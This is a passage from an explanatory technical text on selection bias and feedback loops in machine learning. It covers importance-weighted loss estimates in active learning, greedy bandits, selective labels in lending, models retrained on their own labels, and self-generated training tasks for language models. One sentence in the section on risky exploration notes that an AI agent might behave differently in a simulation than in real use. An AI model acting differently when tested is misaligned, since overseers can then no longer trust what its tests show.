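Take a pool of four items, one hard with a loss of 5 and three easy with a loss of 1 each, so that $R = 2$. The learner draws two items, and at each step the hard item is three times as likely to come up as any single easy one. The LURE weights are:

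| Draw | Selection probability of the item | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|
| First, hard | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| First, easy | 1/6 | 1.33 |
| Second, easy after hard | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Second, hard after easy | 3/5 | 0.56 |
| Second, easy after easy | 1/5 | 1.67 |

If the hard item comes first, for example, the LURE estimate is $(0.67 \times 5 + 1 \times 1)/2 = 2.17$. These are the estimates for every possible sample:

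| Items drawn | Chance | Plain average | Naive weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, easy | 50% | 3.00 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| Easy, hard | 30% | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.92 | 2.06 |
| Easy, easy | 20% | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Average estimate | | 2.60 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The naive weights are too low in every row. PURE and LURE are correct on average, and both vary far less than the average of two items drawn uniformly at random, which has a standard deviation of 1. They vary less because the selection rule favours high losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the selection probabilities were exactly proportional to the losses, both estimators would equal $R$ in every sample. No learner can select examples this way, because that requires knowing the losses beforehand.

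If the rule can never select the items in some set $I$, both estimators are too low by the same amount, because on average they equal

$$R - \frac1N\sum_{n\in I}\ell_n.$$

Weighted estimates are calculated as if the excluded items had zero loss. In the example, excluding the hard item would lower the average estimate from 2 to 0.75. In the missed-cluster example, if a rule draws at random from everything except group 2, the boundary in group 3 has an estimated error rate of 0% after weighting and the best boundary has 2.5%, so the learner still picks the wrong boundary.

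### Better estimates, slightly worse networks

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the two estimators on fixed models. Both removed the selection bias for linear regression and for a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters. A Bayesian network uses a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. The corrected estimates also varied less than the plain average on a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with classes of unequal size and some wrong labels.

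They then trained models on the corrected losses. Linear regression improved and came close to the best possible fit with only a few labels. The Bayesian networks got slightly worse on MNIST, a little more in accuracy than in test loss, even though the corrected loss estimate had no bias and less variance. The pattern was similar with pictures of clothing, balanced digits and a different type of Bayesian network.

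Their explanation is that the selection bias partly cancels the overfitting bias. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, while active learning makes it too high by picking hard examples. Suppose a network's true loss is 0.50, and fitting would lower its loss on a representative training set to 0.40. On harder examples the measured loss might be 0.48, and weighting them to correct for the selection would return it to 0.40. The measurements fit this pattern. Linear regression showed little overfitting. For the network on MNIST, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign, and on the clothing pictures the overfitting bias was much larger.

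But this explanation is incomplete, because training depends on which parameters have the lowest loss, not on how accurate that loss is. Adding 0.08 to the loss of every candidate would bring the measured loss closer to the true loss without changing which candidate has the lowest. The hard examples must also change the ranking of the candidates in a useful way, perhaps by discouraging the network from fitting a few easy examples too closely. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that active learning acts as an improvised form of regularization, which limits overfitting, but the cancelling totals do not demonstrate this.

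Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested whether overfitting makes the correction useless by using networks that should overfit less. A depth uncertainty network averages the predictions of shallow and deep versions of itself and relies on the shallow ones while data are scarce. If the explanation is right, the correction should help these networks. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, they overfitted less than the Bayesian networks used for comparison. LURE again removed the selection bias, but training with it made no difference to the test loss.

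This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the paper is inconsistent about which bias was larger. The introduction says selection bias exceeded overfitting bias in these networks, but the section on overfitting says the opposite about the three datasets it shows. If that section is right, the cancellation account predicts the result, since removing a small selection bias hardly matters when a large overfitting bias remains.

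Murray and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A model's expected error is the sum of a part due to bias and a part due to variance, which is the model's sensitivity to the particular training sample. Weighting the examples reduces the bias but usually increases the variance. For instance, if 90 of 100 examples have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 5.5, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average of 31 equally weighted examples. This matters little for a straight line, which has few parameters, but a flexible network may lose as much from the added noise as it gains from the lower bias. This would explain results where weighting changes nothing. It fits the MNIST result less well, since the corrected loss there was no noisier than the plain one, at least for a fixed model.

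### Why weights fade in deep networks

A third explanation, which comes from work outside active learning, is that weighting examples may have little effect on a network trained for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data this effect had mostly disappeared. They also took a majority vote of nine networks for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values, agreement was 78%.

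A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it need not sacrifice one for another, and each example's loss can approach zero however the examples are weighted. Many different networks achieve this. For some simple networks, theorists have shown that ordinary training settles on a boundary that depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why the effect of weighting fades. *Contextures* (2025) proves that a broad class of weighting methods cannot improve on plain training when a model has many more parameters than examples, because both produce nearly the same model.

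The weights still change what the network learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could separate the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights, so the weights help only if training stops early.

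Other changes to training can preserve the effect of example weights. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The drawback is that a weight's influence then depends on the strength of the penalty, an otherwise unrelated setting. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) changes the loss function instead. The usual loss shrinks exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, weights keep their influence even after the network fits every training example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies networks in which only the last layer is retrained. The weights matter again there because there are fewer adjustable parameters than examples.

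During pretraining, a language model typically sees most of its text only a few times and does not fit it perfectly, so weighting the examples can have a lasting effect. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is more like the cats and dogs experiment, and Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights fade when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases.

### Models that score their own training data

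Language models now often help select their own training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that score the data once before training from those that update the scores as the model changes. Some methods weight examples instead of selecting them. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one that gives more weight to examples with higher loss, and reports faster convergence and better performance. Unlike inverse-probability weights, these weights deliberately move the training mix further from the target distribution, because the model may learn more from difficult examples.

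The scores depend on the model that produces them. *QAQ* (2026) selects synthetic programming exercises by measuring how well each answer predicts its question. Rankings from different models had correlations of only 0.63 to 0.80, where 1 would mean identical order. *QAQ* argues that this bias does not reinforce itself, because the scores are computed once and the ranking hardly changed after fine-tuning, with a correlation above 0.9. That is reasonable for a single round of selection, but it does not rule out reinforcement in a system that rescores its data after every round.

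Scores can also favour features unrelated to quality. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) selected worked solutions from three teacher models for a student model to learn from. Random selection took a third from each teacher. Selecting the solutions to which the student gave the highest average probability took 48% from one teacher and 7% from another. Part of the problem is that repetition makes text more predictable. The student's probability for a word nearly doubled when the phrase containing it was repeated, so repetitive solutions got higher scores. Scoring each step with less of the preceding text raised the 7% share to 36%.

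Most of these methods keep the top-scoring examples and discard the rest, so positivity fails and weighting cannot correct the selection. The trained model may still be better. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a linear classifier with $N$ input features and $P$ training examples, where $P$ is much larger than $N$. Under ideal conditions, the best strategy is to keep only the $2N$ hardest examples, those closest to the true boundary. With 40 features and 4,000 examples, that means keeping 80, or 2% of the data. Training on all the examples with squared loss gives an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt P$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Training on only the hardest examples gives an error that shrinks like $1/P$, so twice as much data halves it.

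The result depends heavily on ideal conditions: the labels contain no mistakes, a straight boundary fits the target distribution perfectly, and the scoring rule already uses the correct direction of that boundary. In the missed-cluster example, the learner also concentrated on items near a boundary, but the boundary was wrong, and a region far from it had unexpected labels. When examples are scarce compared with features, Dohmatob instead advises keeping a share of the easiest examples if the scoring rule is excellent, and keeping everything if it is less accurate.

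### When to weight

Weighting is most likely to improve training when the model is too simple to fit all the data, or when training stops before the model fits it. The weights should also be moderate, and the selection rule must give every important item a real chance of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues add that correction matters more when rare examples are heavily overrepresented, and less when the pool differs from the target distribution, since that difference may be much larger than the selection bias. There is little reason to expect weighting to help a large network trained until it fits everything. A developer can train the network with and without weights and compare the results on a random sample.

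The case for weighting is much clearer in evaluation, because the weights cannot make a fixed model worse and the evaluator wants to know the average loss on the target distribution. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, shows that training results can be a misleading substitute for evaluation. He compared two types of Bayesian network by how well they learned from digits they had selected themselves. One type did better with ordinary training and the other with LURE, although the correction did not change the quality of either approximation. When he used the networks to pick test items for estimating the loss of a fixed model, removing the bias was the only sensible choice. The main drawback is variance, which the evaluator can estimate and report. The labels must still come from outside the training set, because weighting does not remove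 overfitting bias.

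## Feedback loops in which early errors are never corrected

The learner that placed its boundary inside group 3 never queried group 2, so no later label could reveal the mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which a model shapes its data and the data then shape the model. Whether a feedback loop corrects or preserves an error often depends on the error's direction. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and the results lower its estimate, but a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it and gets no new data to correct the low estimate.

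### Overrated and underrated options

Suppose a greedy learner can choose between an old option, known to succeed half the time, and a new option it has never tried. It starts with the new option and drops it as soon as failures outnumber successes, because the option's average is then below one half. From then on it uses only the old option, and those results can't change its estimate of the new one.

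If the new option really succeeds 60% of the time, the learner should keep it. Let $r$ be the probability that failures ever get ahead by one. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and that is enough. If the first try succeeds, failures have to gain two places, one after the other, which has probability $r^2$. Therefore

$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2,$$

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The second is the right one, because an option that succeeds more often than it fails has some chance of never falling behind. (This is the classic problem of the gambler's ruin.) The learner abandons the better option for good in two runs out of three, and in 40% of runs it does so after a single try.

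If the new option succeeds only 40% of the time, the learner will always drop it eventually, after five tries on average. By overrating it, the learner therefore loses about half a success in total, whereas by underrating the 60% option it loses one success in every ten rounds, forever.

A longer trial period helps. If the learner has to try the new option ten times before judging it, the chance of abandoning the 60% option falls from 67% to 41%. With 100 compulsory tries it falls to about 3.5%.

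A learner can detect that it has overrated an option only if it measures results per try. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) mention police who keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate. A program that ranks neighbourhoods by total recorded crimes can cause this, because every patrol adds to the total of the neighbourhood it visits. Dividing each total by the number of patrols would reveal when a neighbourhood was no worse than the others.

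### When a greedy learner recovers

In the example, the learner already knew the old option's success rate. If both rates are unknown, the old option might do badly enough to send the learner back to the new one, but this is not guaranteed. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes a standard case in which a greedy learner tries each option once. If the better option fails and the other succeeds, the learner never returns to the better one, because its average remains zero and the other's always stays above zero. With success rates of 60% and 50%, this happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) extends this to any fixed number of initial tries, where, if the gap between two options is small, the chance that a greedy learner never returns to one of them is at least of the same order as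 the gap.

Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck on problems with a finite list of possible reward functions. They call a false hypothesis a "decoy" if it ranks the wrong option best but correctly predicts that option's average reward. In the running example, the decoy is the belief that the new option succeeds 40% of the time. A learner that believes this will choose the old option and see it succeed half the time, as it expected.

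If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts by trying each option once has a nonzero, though possibly very small, chance of staying with the wrong option forever. If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's average loss per round shrinks to zero. For example, suppose the learner knows that the two success rates add up to 110%. Once it has seen the old option succeed half the time, it can infer, without trying the new option again, that the new one succeeds 60% of the time.

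Such helpful knowledge is unusual. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where rewards depend linearly on an option's features. Greedy learners do better when each decision concerns a different person or situation, rewards depend linearly on the features, and the situations vary enough. This variety makes the learner try different options even though it isn't designed to explore.

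Having many options has a similar effect, which *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) calls "free" exploration. If ten new options each succeed 60% of the time, and the learner moves on to the next whenever it abandons one, it abandons all ten in only $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%, of runs. In the paper's experiments, which repeat those of earlier studies, the greedy rule beat more elaborate methods. The paper recommends it as a baseline for problems with many options and little time.

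### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Similarly, employers learn about the skills of only the people they hire, and a parole board sees reoffending only among the prisoners it releases. This is called the selective labels problem. If the bank wrongly accepts someone, the default enters its data and lowers the scores of similar applicants, but if it wrongly rejects someone, it gets no data on whether that person would have repaid.

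*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that starting with a random sample does not prevent this feedback loop. The proof uses a group that makes up a tenth of all cases and shares no features with the rest. Suppose that loans to this group earn on average 0.1 more than the bank's minimum, on a scale where individual results have a standard deviation of 1. If the initial sample contains 25 members of the group, the standard error of their average is 0.2, so the estimate falls below the minimum 31% of the time. When that happens, the bank rejects every later applicant from the group. No amount of data from other customers can correct the estimate, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

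Their remedy is to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Let $x$ be an applicant's features, $\hat y(x)$ the predicted result and $c$ the minimum. The bank accepts the applicant if

$$\hat y(x) + \rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x} > c.$$

The matrix $A$ summarizes the features of everyone accepted so far. The square root is large for applicants unlike those already accepted, and $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus. For the isolated group, the square root is $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ accepted members. With $\rho = 1$ and 25 members, the bonus is 0.2, so the bank keeps lending to the group even if its estimate is 0.1 below the minimum. The bank would need about 100 results with the same average before it rejected the group. The bonus shrinks when the bank gets new results, so a single unlucky sample is less likely to exclude a group for good.

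The theory guarantees that the average loss per case falls to zero, and halving that loss takes about four times as many cases. For a learner that accepts everyone for a while and then settles on a rule permanently, the corresponding guarantee requires eight times as many.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, including credit applications, bank marketing and blood donation. They fitted an initial model to 5% of each dataset and presented the rest one case or one batch at a time, revealing labels only for accepted cases. The penalty for a wrong decision was the distance between the minimum and the case's expected result, estimated with a model fitted to the full dataset. They compared the method with six others. One was purely greedy, and the rest added randomness or a bonus that was the same for every case.

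The uncertainty bonus had the lowest total loss in 33 of the 40 comparisons that the main text reports. These are some of the results when half of all cases fell below the minimum:

| Dataset and model | Greedy | Same bonus for everyone | Uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, linear | 14.7 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| German credit, logistic | 35.7 | 23.2 | 20.3 |
| Bank marketing, linear | 164.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 |
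| Bank marketing, logistic | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| Eye state from brain signals, linear | 256.5 | 96.9 | 119.7 |

Greedy learning performed poorly in many of these tests, but the uniform bonus achieved most of the improvement in the credit data and did better than the uncertainty bonus on the brain signals. Leaning towards acceptance seems to matter more than measuring uncertainty precisely. The comparison also makes every method with a bonus or randomness look better than it should, because the researchers tuned each one for the best result on each dataset. A real bank could not tune them this way because it would need the outcomes of the applicants it had rejected.

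The same problem now arises inside AI systems. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu et al., 2026) proposes using a small model to predict which training prompts, reasoning steps or tool calls are worth running on a large one. The small model then learns from the results of the runs it selected. If it wrongly scores a type of task as useless, the large model never runs those tasks, so the score is never corrected.

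### Models retrained on their own labels

Feedback loops can also make an error larger. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models whose outputs end up in their later training data. For example, people might use an image-tagging model to label their photographs and post the labeled photographs online, where the developer collects them to train the next version.

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new picture "nurse". If this model supplies half of the new labels and people supply the rest, the share of nurses in the new data is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67% = 83%. A model that samples its answers, assigning "nurse" with a probability of two thirds, keeps the share at 67%.

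Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the proportions in their training data. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in those proportions. If people label $m$ new examples in each round and the model labels $k$, the model's bias relative to the original data never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The formula follows from the steady state, where the error in the training data stops changing. If the training data are off by $b$, the model is off by at most $b+\delta$. Human labels are assumed to have no error, so the new data are off by at most $\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$. Setting this equal to $b$ gives $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta$, and adding $\delta$ for the model's own error gives the bound. The bias can be at most twice $\delta$ when the model supplies half of the new labels, and five times $\delta$ when it supplies 80%. Without new human labels,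 there is no limit. The result also assumes that the pictures don't change and that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset.

In their first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs. The researchers began with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The drift may have been so small because image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly tend to reproduce its proportions, even though they don't sample. The models also became more accurate overall because they had more data, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

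The second experiment used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, an error of 20 points. The bound allows this error to grow to two or five times its size, which would take the prediction past 100%, so the bound sets no useful limit here. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" for 95% of pictures when they had produced half of the new labels, and for 97% when they had produced four fifths. In activities where most people were male, the models came to predict "male" more often.

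They also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to complete sentences, with 80% of each round's new text coming from the model. One version sampled its words, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a rough sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the lack of any guarantee that beam search is calibrated.

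Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model lowered the final figure from 5.7 to 0.8, because the model imitated its training data more closely. But it also became much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 32 to 599.

Sampling also makes individual predictions less accurate. In the hospital example, always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right only $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 56\%$ of the time. A calibrated model also preserves any bias in the human labels, so calibration limits amplification but doesn't correct the original error.

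### How far a self-selected sample can drift

Rodemann and Bailie derive a more general limit on how far a learner's choices can move its training sample from the initial random one. They measure this shift by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the data points of one sample would have to move to match the other. Let $D$ be the diameter of the data space, the largest possible distance between two data points. No two samples can be further apart than $D$.

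If each round changes $m$ of the $n$ items in the sample, the distance between the initial sample $\hat P_0$ and the sample $\hat P_T$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$W(\hat P_0, \hat P_T) \le \frac{1-L^T}{1-L}\cdot\frac{m}{n}\,D.$$

The first round moves at most a fraction $m/n$ of the items, each by at most $D$. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the selection rule, which means that the samples the rule produces can differ at most $L$ times as much as the models and samples it starts from. Each later round moves the sample at most $L$ times as far as the round before, and adding up these bounds gives the formula. The lemma implies that a larger $L$ allows more variation, although one passage in the paper says it allows less.

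The condition requires the selection to vary smoothly with the model, which excludes many common rules. For example, a rule that always takes the highest-scoring item can switch to a different item after a tiny change in the scores. Similarly, a classifier that labels its own data has to add probabilities instead of definite labels. To turn the limit on drift into a limit on prediction error, Rodemann and Bailie also assume a smooth loss function, a bounded set of models and a random initial sample, but they assume nothing about the distribution of the data that the learner selects.

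With $L = 0.5$ and 1% of the sample changed per round, the drift can never exceed

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.5}\,D = 0.02\,D,$$

or 2% of the diameter, however long the process runs. This is a reassuring figure, but no rule that changes only 1% of a sample can have a constant of 0.5 for all possible samples. Two samples at opposite ends of the data space are a distance $D$ apart, and changing 1% of each leaves them at least $0.98D$ apart. The constant for such a rule is therefore at least 0.98, and the limit is at least half the diameter. The proof requires the condition only for samples that the algorithm actually reaches, so the 2% figure can hold for a particular run in which the changes really do shrink by half each time. The developer would have to check this during the run.

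The proof also accounts only for how the sample changes between rounds, but the rule depends on the model too. The bound holds only if $L$ describes the whole round, including the refitting.

The limit is uninformative for a learner that adds one item at a time. Rodemann and Bailie give $L = (n-1)/n$ for this case, so $1 - L = 1/n$ and the long-run limit is

$$\frac{1/n}{1/n}\,D = D.$$

This is true of any two samples, whatever the learner does. The bound is more useful early on, when the drift is at most $D\,(1-(1-1/n)^T)$. With 10,000 items and 100 rounds, that is just under 1% of the diameter. But simply counting the changed items gives almost the same limit, because changing 100 of 10,000 items can move the sample by at most 1% of the diameter.

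Because the bound holds for all rounds at once, a developer can use it to decide when to stop self-labelling. In the paper's example, a model predicts pipeline failures from age and pressure. It starts with 10,000 labelled pipelines and adds pipelines it has labelled itself, one at a time. The developer wants 95% confidence that the model's true loss exceeds its training loss by no more than 0.2. The initial random sample uses 0.163 of that 0.2, and the rest allows 153 self-labelled pipelines. The constants are only examples, and one doesn't match the paper's formula. With the value the paper states, the initial sample would use 0.26, which exceeds the limit before any self-labelling.

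### Deliberate exploration and its price

The direct way to correct an underestimate of an option is to keep trying the option occasionally. In the first example, suppose the learner faces 10,000 rounds and spends 1% of them on the option that looks worse. If that option succeeds 40% of the time, the learner loses about ten successes over the 100 tries. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the learner would lose about 1,000 successes by never returning to it, and 100 tries would average below one half in less than 2% of runs.

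Exploration does not always help, however. According to Jiang and colleagues, a study of spam filters found that a simple greedy filter did better than one that randomly let through some messages it would otherwise have blocked. If the messages a filter receives are varied enough, it may learn what it needs without deliberate exploration.

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to explore in a system where a small model selects which tasks a large one runs. The system can mix its usual choices with random ones, or run a random share of the tasks that the small model rejected. Relaxing the selection rule is not enough if tasks below some score still have no chance of being selected. Suppose a fifth of all tasks are useful and the small model identifies them perfectly with negligible computation. Running only those tasks takes 20% of the computation needed to run everything. Auditing 5% of the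 rejected tasks adds 0.05 × 80% = 4 percentage points, for a total of 24%, or about a quarter of the computation needed to run everything. Because the audit's selection probabilities are known, inverse-probability weighting can correct the small model's training data.

Random audits cost more than uncertainty bonuses but can reveal errors that the bonuses miss. Suppose a bank earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 9 on each default, so it breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay. Lending to applicants with an 85% chance of repaying costs 0.5 per loan on average. Lending to randomly chosen rejected applicants, of whom perhaps half would repay, costs 4 per loan. An uncertainty bonus is cheaper because it mostly selects borderline or unfamiliar applicants. But applicants the model confidently rejects still get no loans, so positivity fails for them, and only a random audit will show whether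 the model is wrong about them.

The people harmed by exploration are often not the ones who benefit from it. Half of the audited borrowers would default, and the bank's better model would mainly help later applicants. Slivkins and colleagues note that this may seem unfair to current users. They add that a platform where users choose for themselves cannot force anyone to try unfamiliar products.

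When a failed attempt can do serious harm, exploration may be unacceptable even if it is rare. Suppose an untested option would gain 1,000 successes over its lifetime if it is safe, but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster on the first try. On average, trying it does more good than harm only if the disaster is less bad than losing about 99,000 successes. The learner has never tried the option, so the 1% estimate also has to come from another source. A developer can let an AI agent try a risky action in a simulation first, and a bank can start with a small loan. But an agent might behave differently in a simulation, and someone who repays a small loan might default on a large one.

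## Language models that generate their own training tasks

A language model can write the tasks it practises on, whereas the learners in the previous section chose among existing applicants, prompts or options. Training then changes which tasks the model tends to write. Two systems from 2025 are the usual starting points. Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, which practises on short Python programs, and Huang and colleagues built R-Zero, which writes questions in ordinary language.

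### Setting a task and scoring the attempts

In Absolute Zero, one model plays two roles under different prompts. For the simplest type of task, a round works like this:

1. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes the correct answer.
3. As solver, the model tries several times to predict the output.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer earns more if the task was difficult but not impossible.
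5. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely, in both roles.

Other tasks ask for an input that produces a given output, or for a program that fits some examples.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. Because there is no interpreter to supply the answers, R-Zero treats the Solver's most frequent answer as correct and rewards the Solver for agreeing with it. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

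Absolute Zero and R-Zero both improve models. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 49.9 across nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning before self-training, 52.8 after Absolute Zero and 53.7 after R-Zero.

### Which tasks the reward favours

If a solver's success rate on a task is $p$, the variance of its results across repeated attempts is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task gets no training signal from a task the solver always passes or always fails. If tasks were weighted by $p(1-p)$, a task solved half the time would get a weight of 0.25, and one solved 95% of the time would get about 0.05.

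Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of $1-p$, or zero if every attempt fails. R-Zero gives the Challenger a reward of $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

| Success rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $p(1-p)$ | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Absolute Zero | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| R-Zero | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

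Absolute Zero's reward formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves, but the system has to estimate the solver's success rate, $p$, from a few attempts. If the success rate on a task is 5%, all eight of eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the task then earns no reward. With eight attempts, the expected reward is $1-p-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26%.

These rewards can change the training mix considerably. Suppose that 90% of real tasks are easy, with a success rate of 95%, and 10% are hard, with a success rate of 50%. Weighting each task by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate, raises the hard tasks' share from 10% to 37%. The training log would then show a success rate of 78%, compared with 90.5% in real use.

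Tasks at the extremes of difficulty get no weight, so positivity fails. If the proposer stops writing a type of task because the solver always fails it, the proposer gets no signal when the solver becomes able to learn it. This is the self-confirming loop described in the previous section.

R-Zero can also reward ambiguity, because its $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the majority. A question with two equally plausible readings can split the answers evenly and earn the maximum reward, however capable the Solver becomes.

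### Narrower and longer questions

Yu and colleagues tracked the diversity of R-Zero's questions during training, measured by the variety of two-word sequences. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but the questions were becoming much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct two-word sequences. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length.

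Their own system, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data. It draws 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 examples from the web, so about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The Challenger sees up to five of them before writing a question. The Solver trains on both human and generated questions, keeping those in the middle of the difficulty range. Question length and diversity stayed stable, and average scores improved:

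| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few also differs from R-Zero by giving the Challenger a supervised warm-up and the Solver a new way of selecting questions. Yu and colleagues therefore removed some components one at a time from the larger model with 5% human data. Leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, and dropping the difficulty-based selection lowered it to 69.1. The paper's text gives a smaller loss for the first change than its table does. Training the Challenger therefore helped, but an untrained Challenger with human examples did about as well (68.0) as R-Zero's trained Challenger without them (67.6).

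The choice of human examples also matters. When the researchers drew them from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped in many others. A developer who adds human data to prevent narrowing therefore also influences which subjects the model improves in most.

### The filter between writing and training

A generated task may have no valid answer, for example because its Python program crashes or prints a set whose order changes from run to run. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that removes such tasks by running each program twice and admitting the task only if both runs succeed and give the same output.

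They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the filter on or off, and rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one integer value. These are the final test accuracies, with ranges covering different rewards for the proposer:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
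|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

The two rewards fail for different reasons. If 10 of 16 answers are identical and wrong and the other 6 are correct, the agreement reward gives each wrong answer 10/16 and each correct one 6/16, so training makes the wrong answer more common until all 16 agree on it. Rewarding the true output avoids this, but without the filter, the proposer writes programs whose output is partly random, so no answer is reliably correct.

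Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and their Python results support this. In the artificial language, though, an unfiltered model either stayed near its starting accuracy or fell well below it, depending on the reward. The filter also relies on the interpreter, so even runs with an agreement reward use some outside information about which tasks make sense.

They also report that when they removed the filter and rewarded agreement, the model paradoxically collapsed faster if the proposer judged difficulty by the true outputs than if it used its own claimed answers. They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner tasks, on which the solver reaches a false consensus sooner. This finding needs more evidence, because both Python runs ended near zero, and in the artificial language the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher,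 at 38% against 18%.

A filter that admits some invalid tasks can do damage that is hard to see in average accuracy. When the filter admitted 5% of the invalid tasks, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 16 to 44 percentage points, while test accuracy stayed at 67%. When it admitted 40%, accuracy on the trained type of task was 0.4%, but average accuracy across a broader set that included other types was 33%, slightly above where it started.

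However, the filter cannot supply new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool even with a strict filter, and the model mostly retrained on old tasks before it stopped improving. Loosening the filter did not help. In one run, Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps, and 350 steps later accuracy was 48% instead of 69%. The same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

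### When another round adds nothing new

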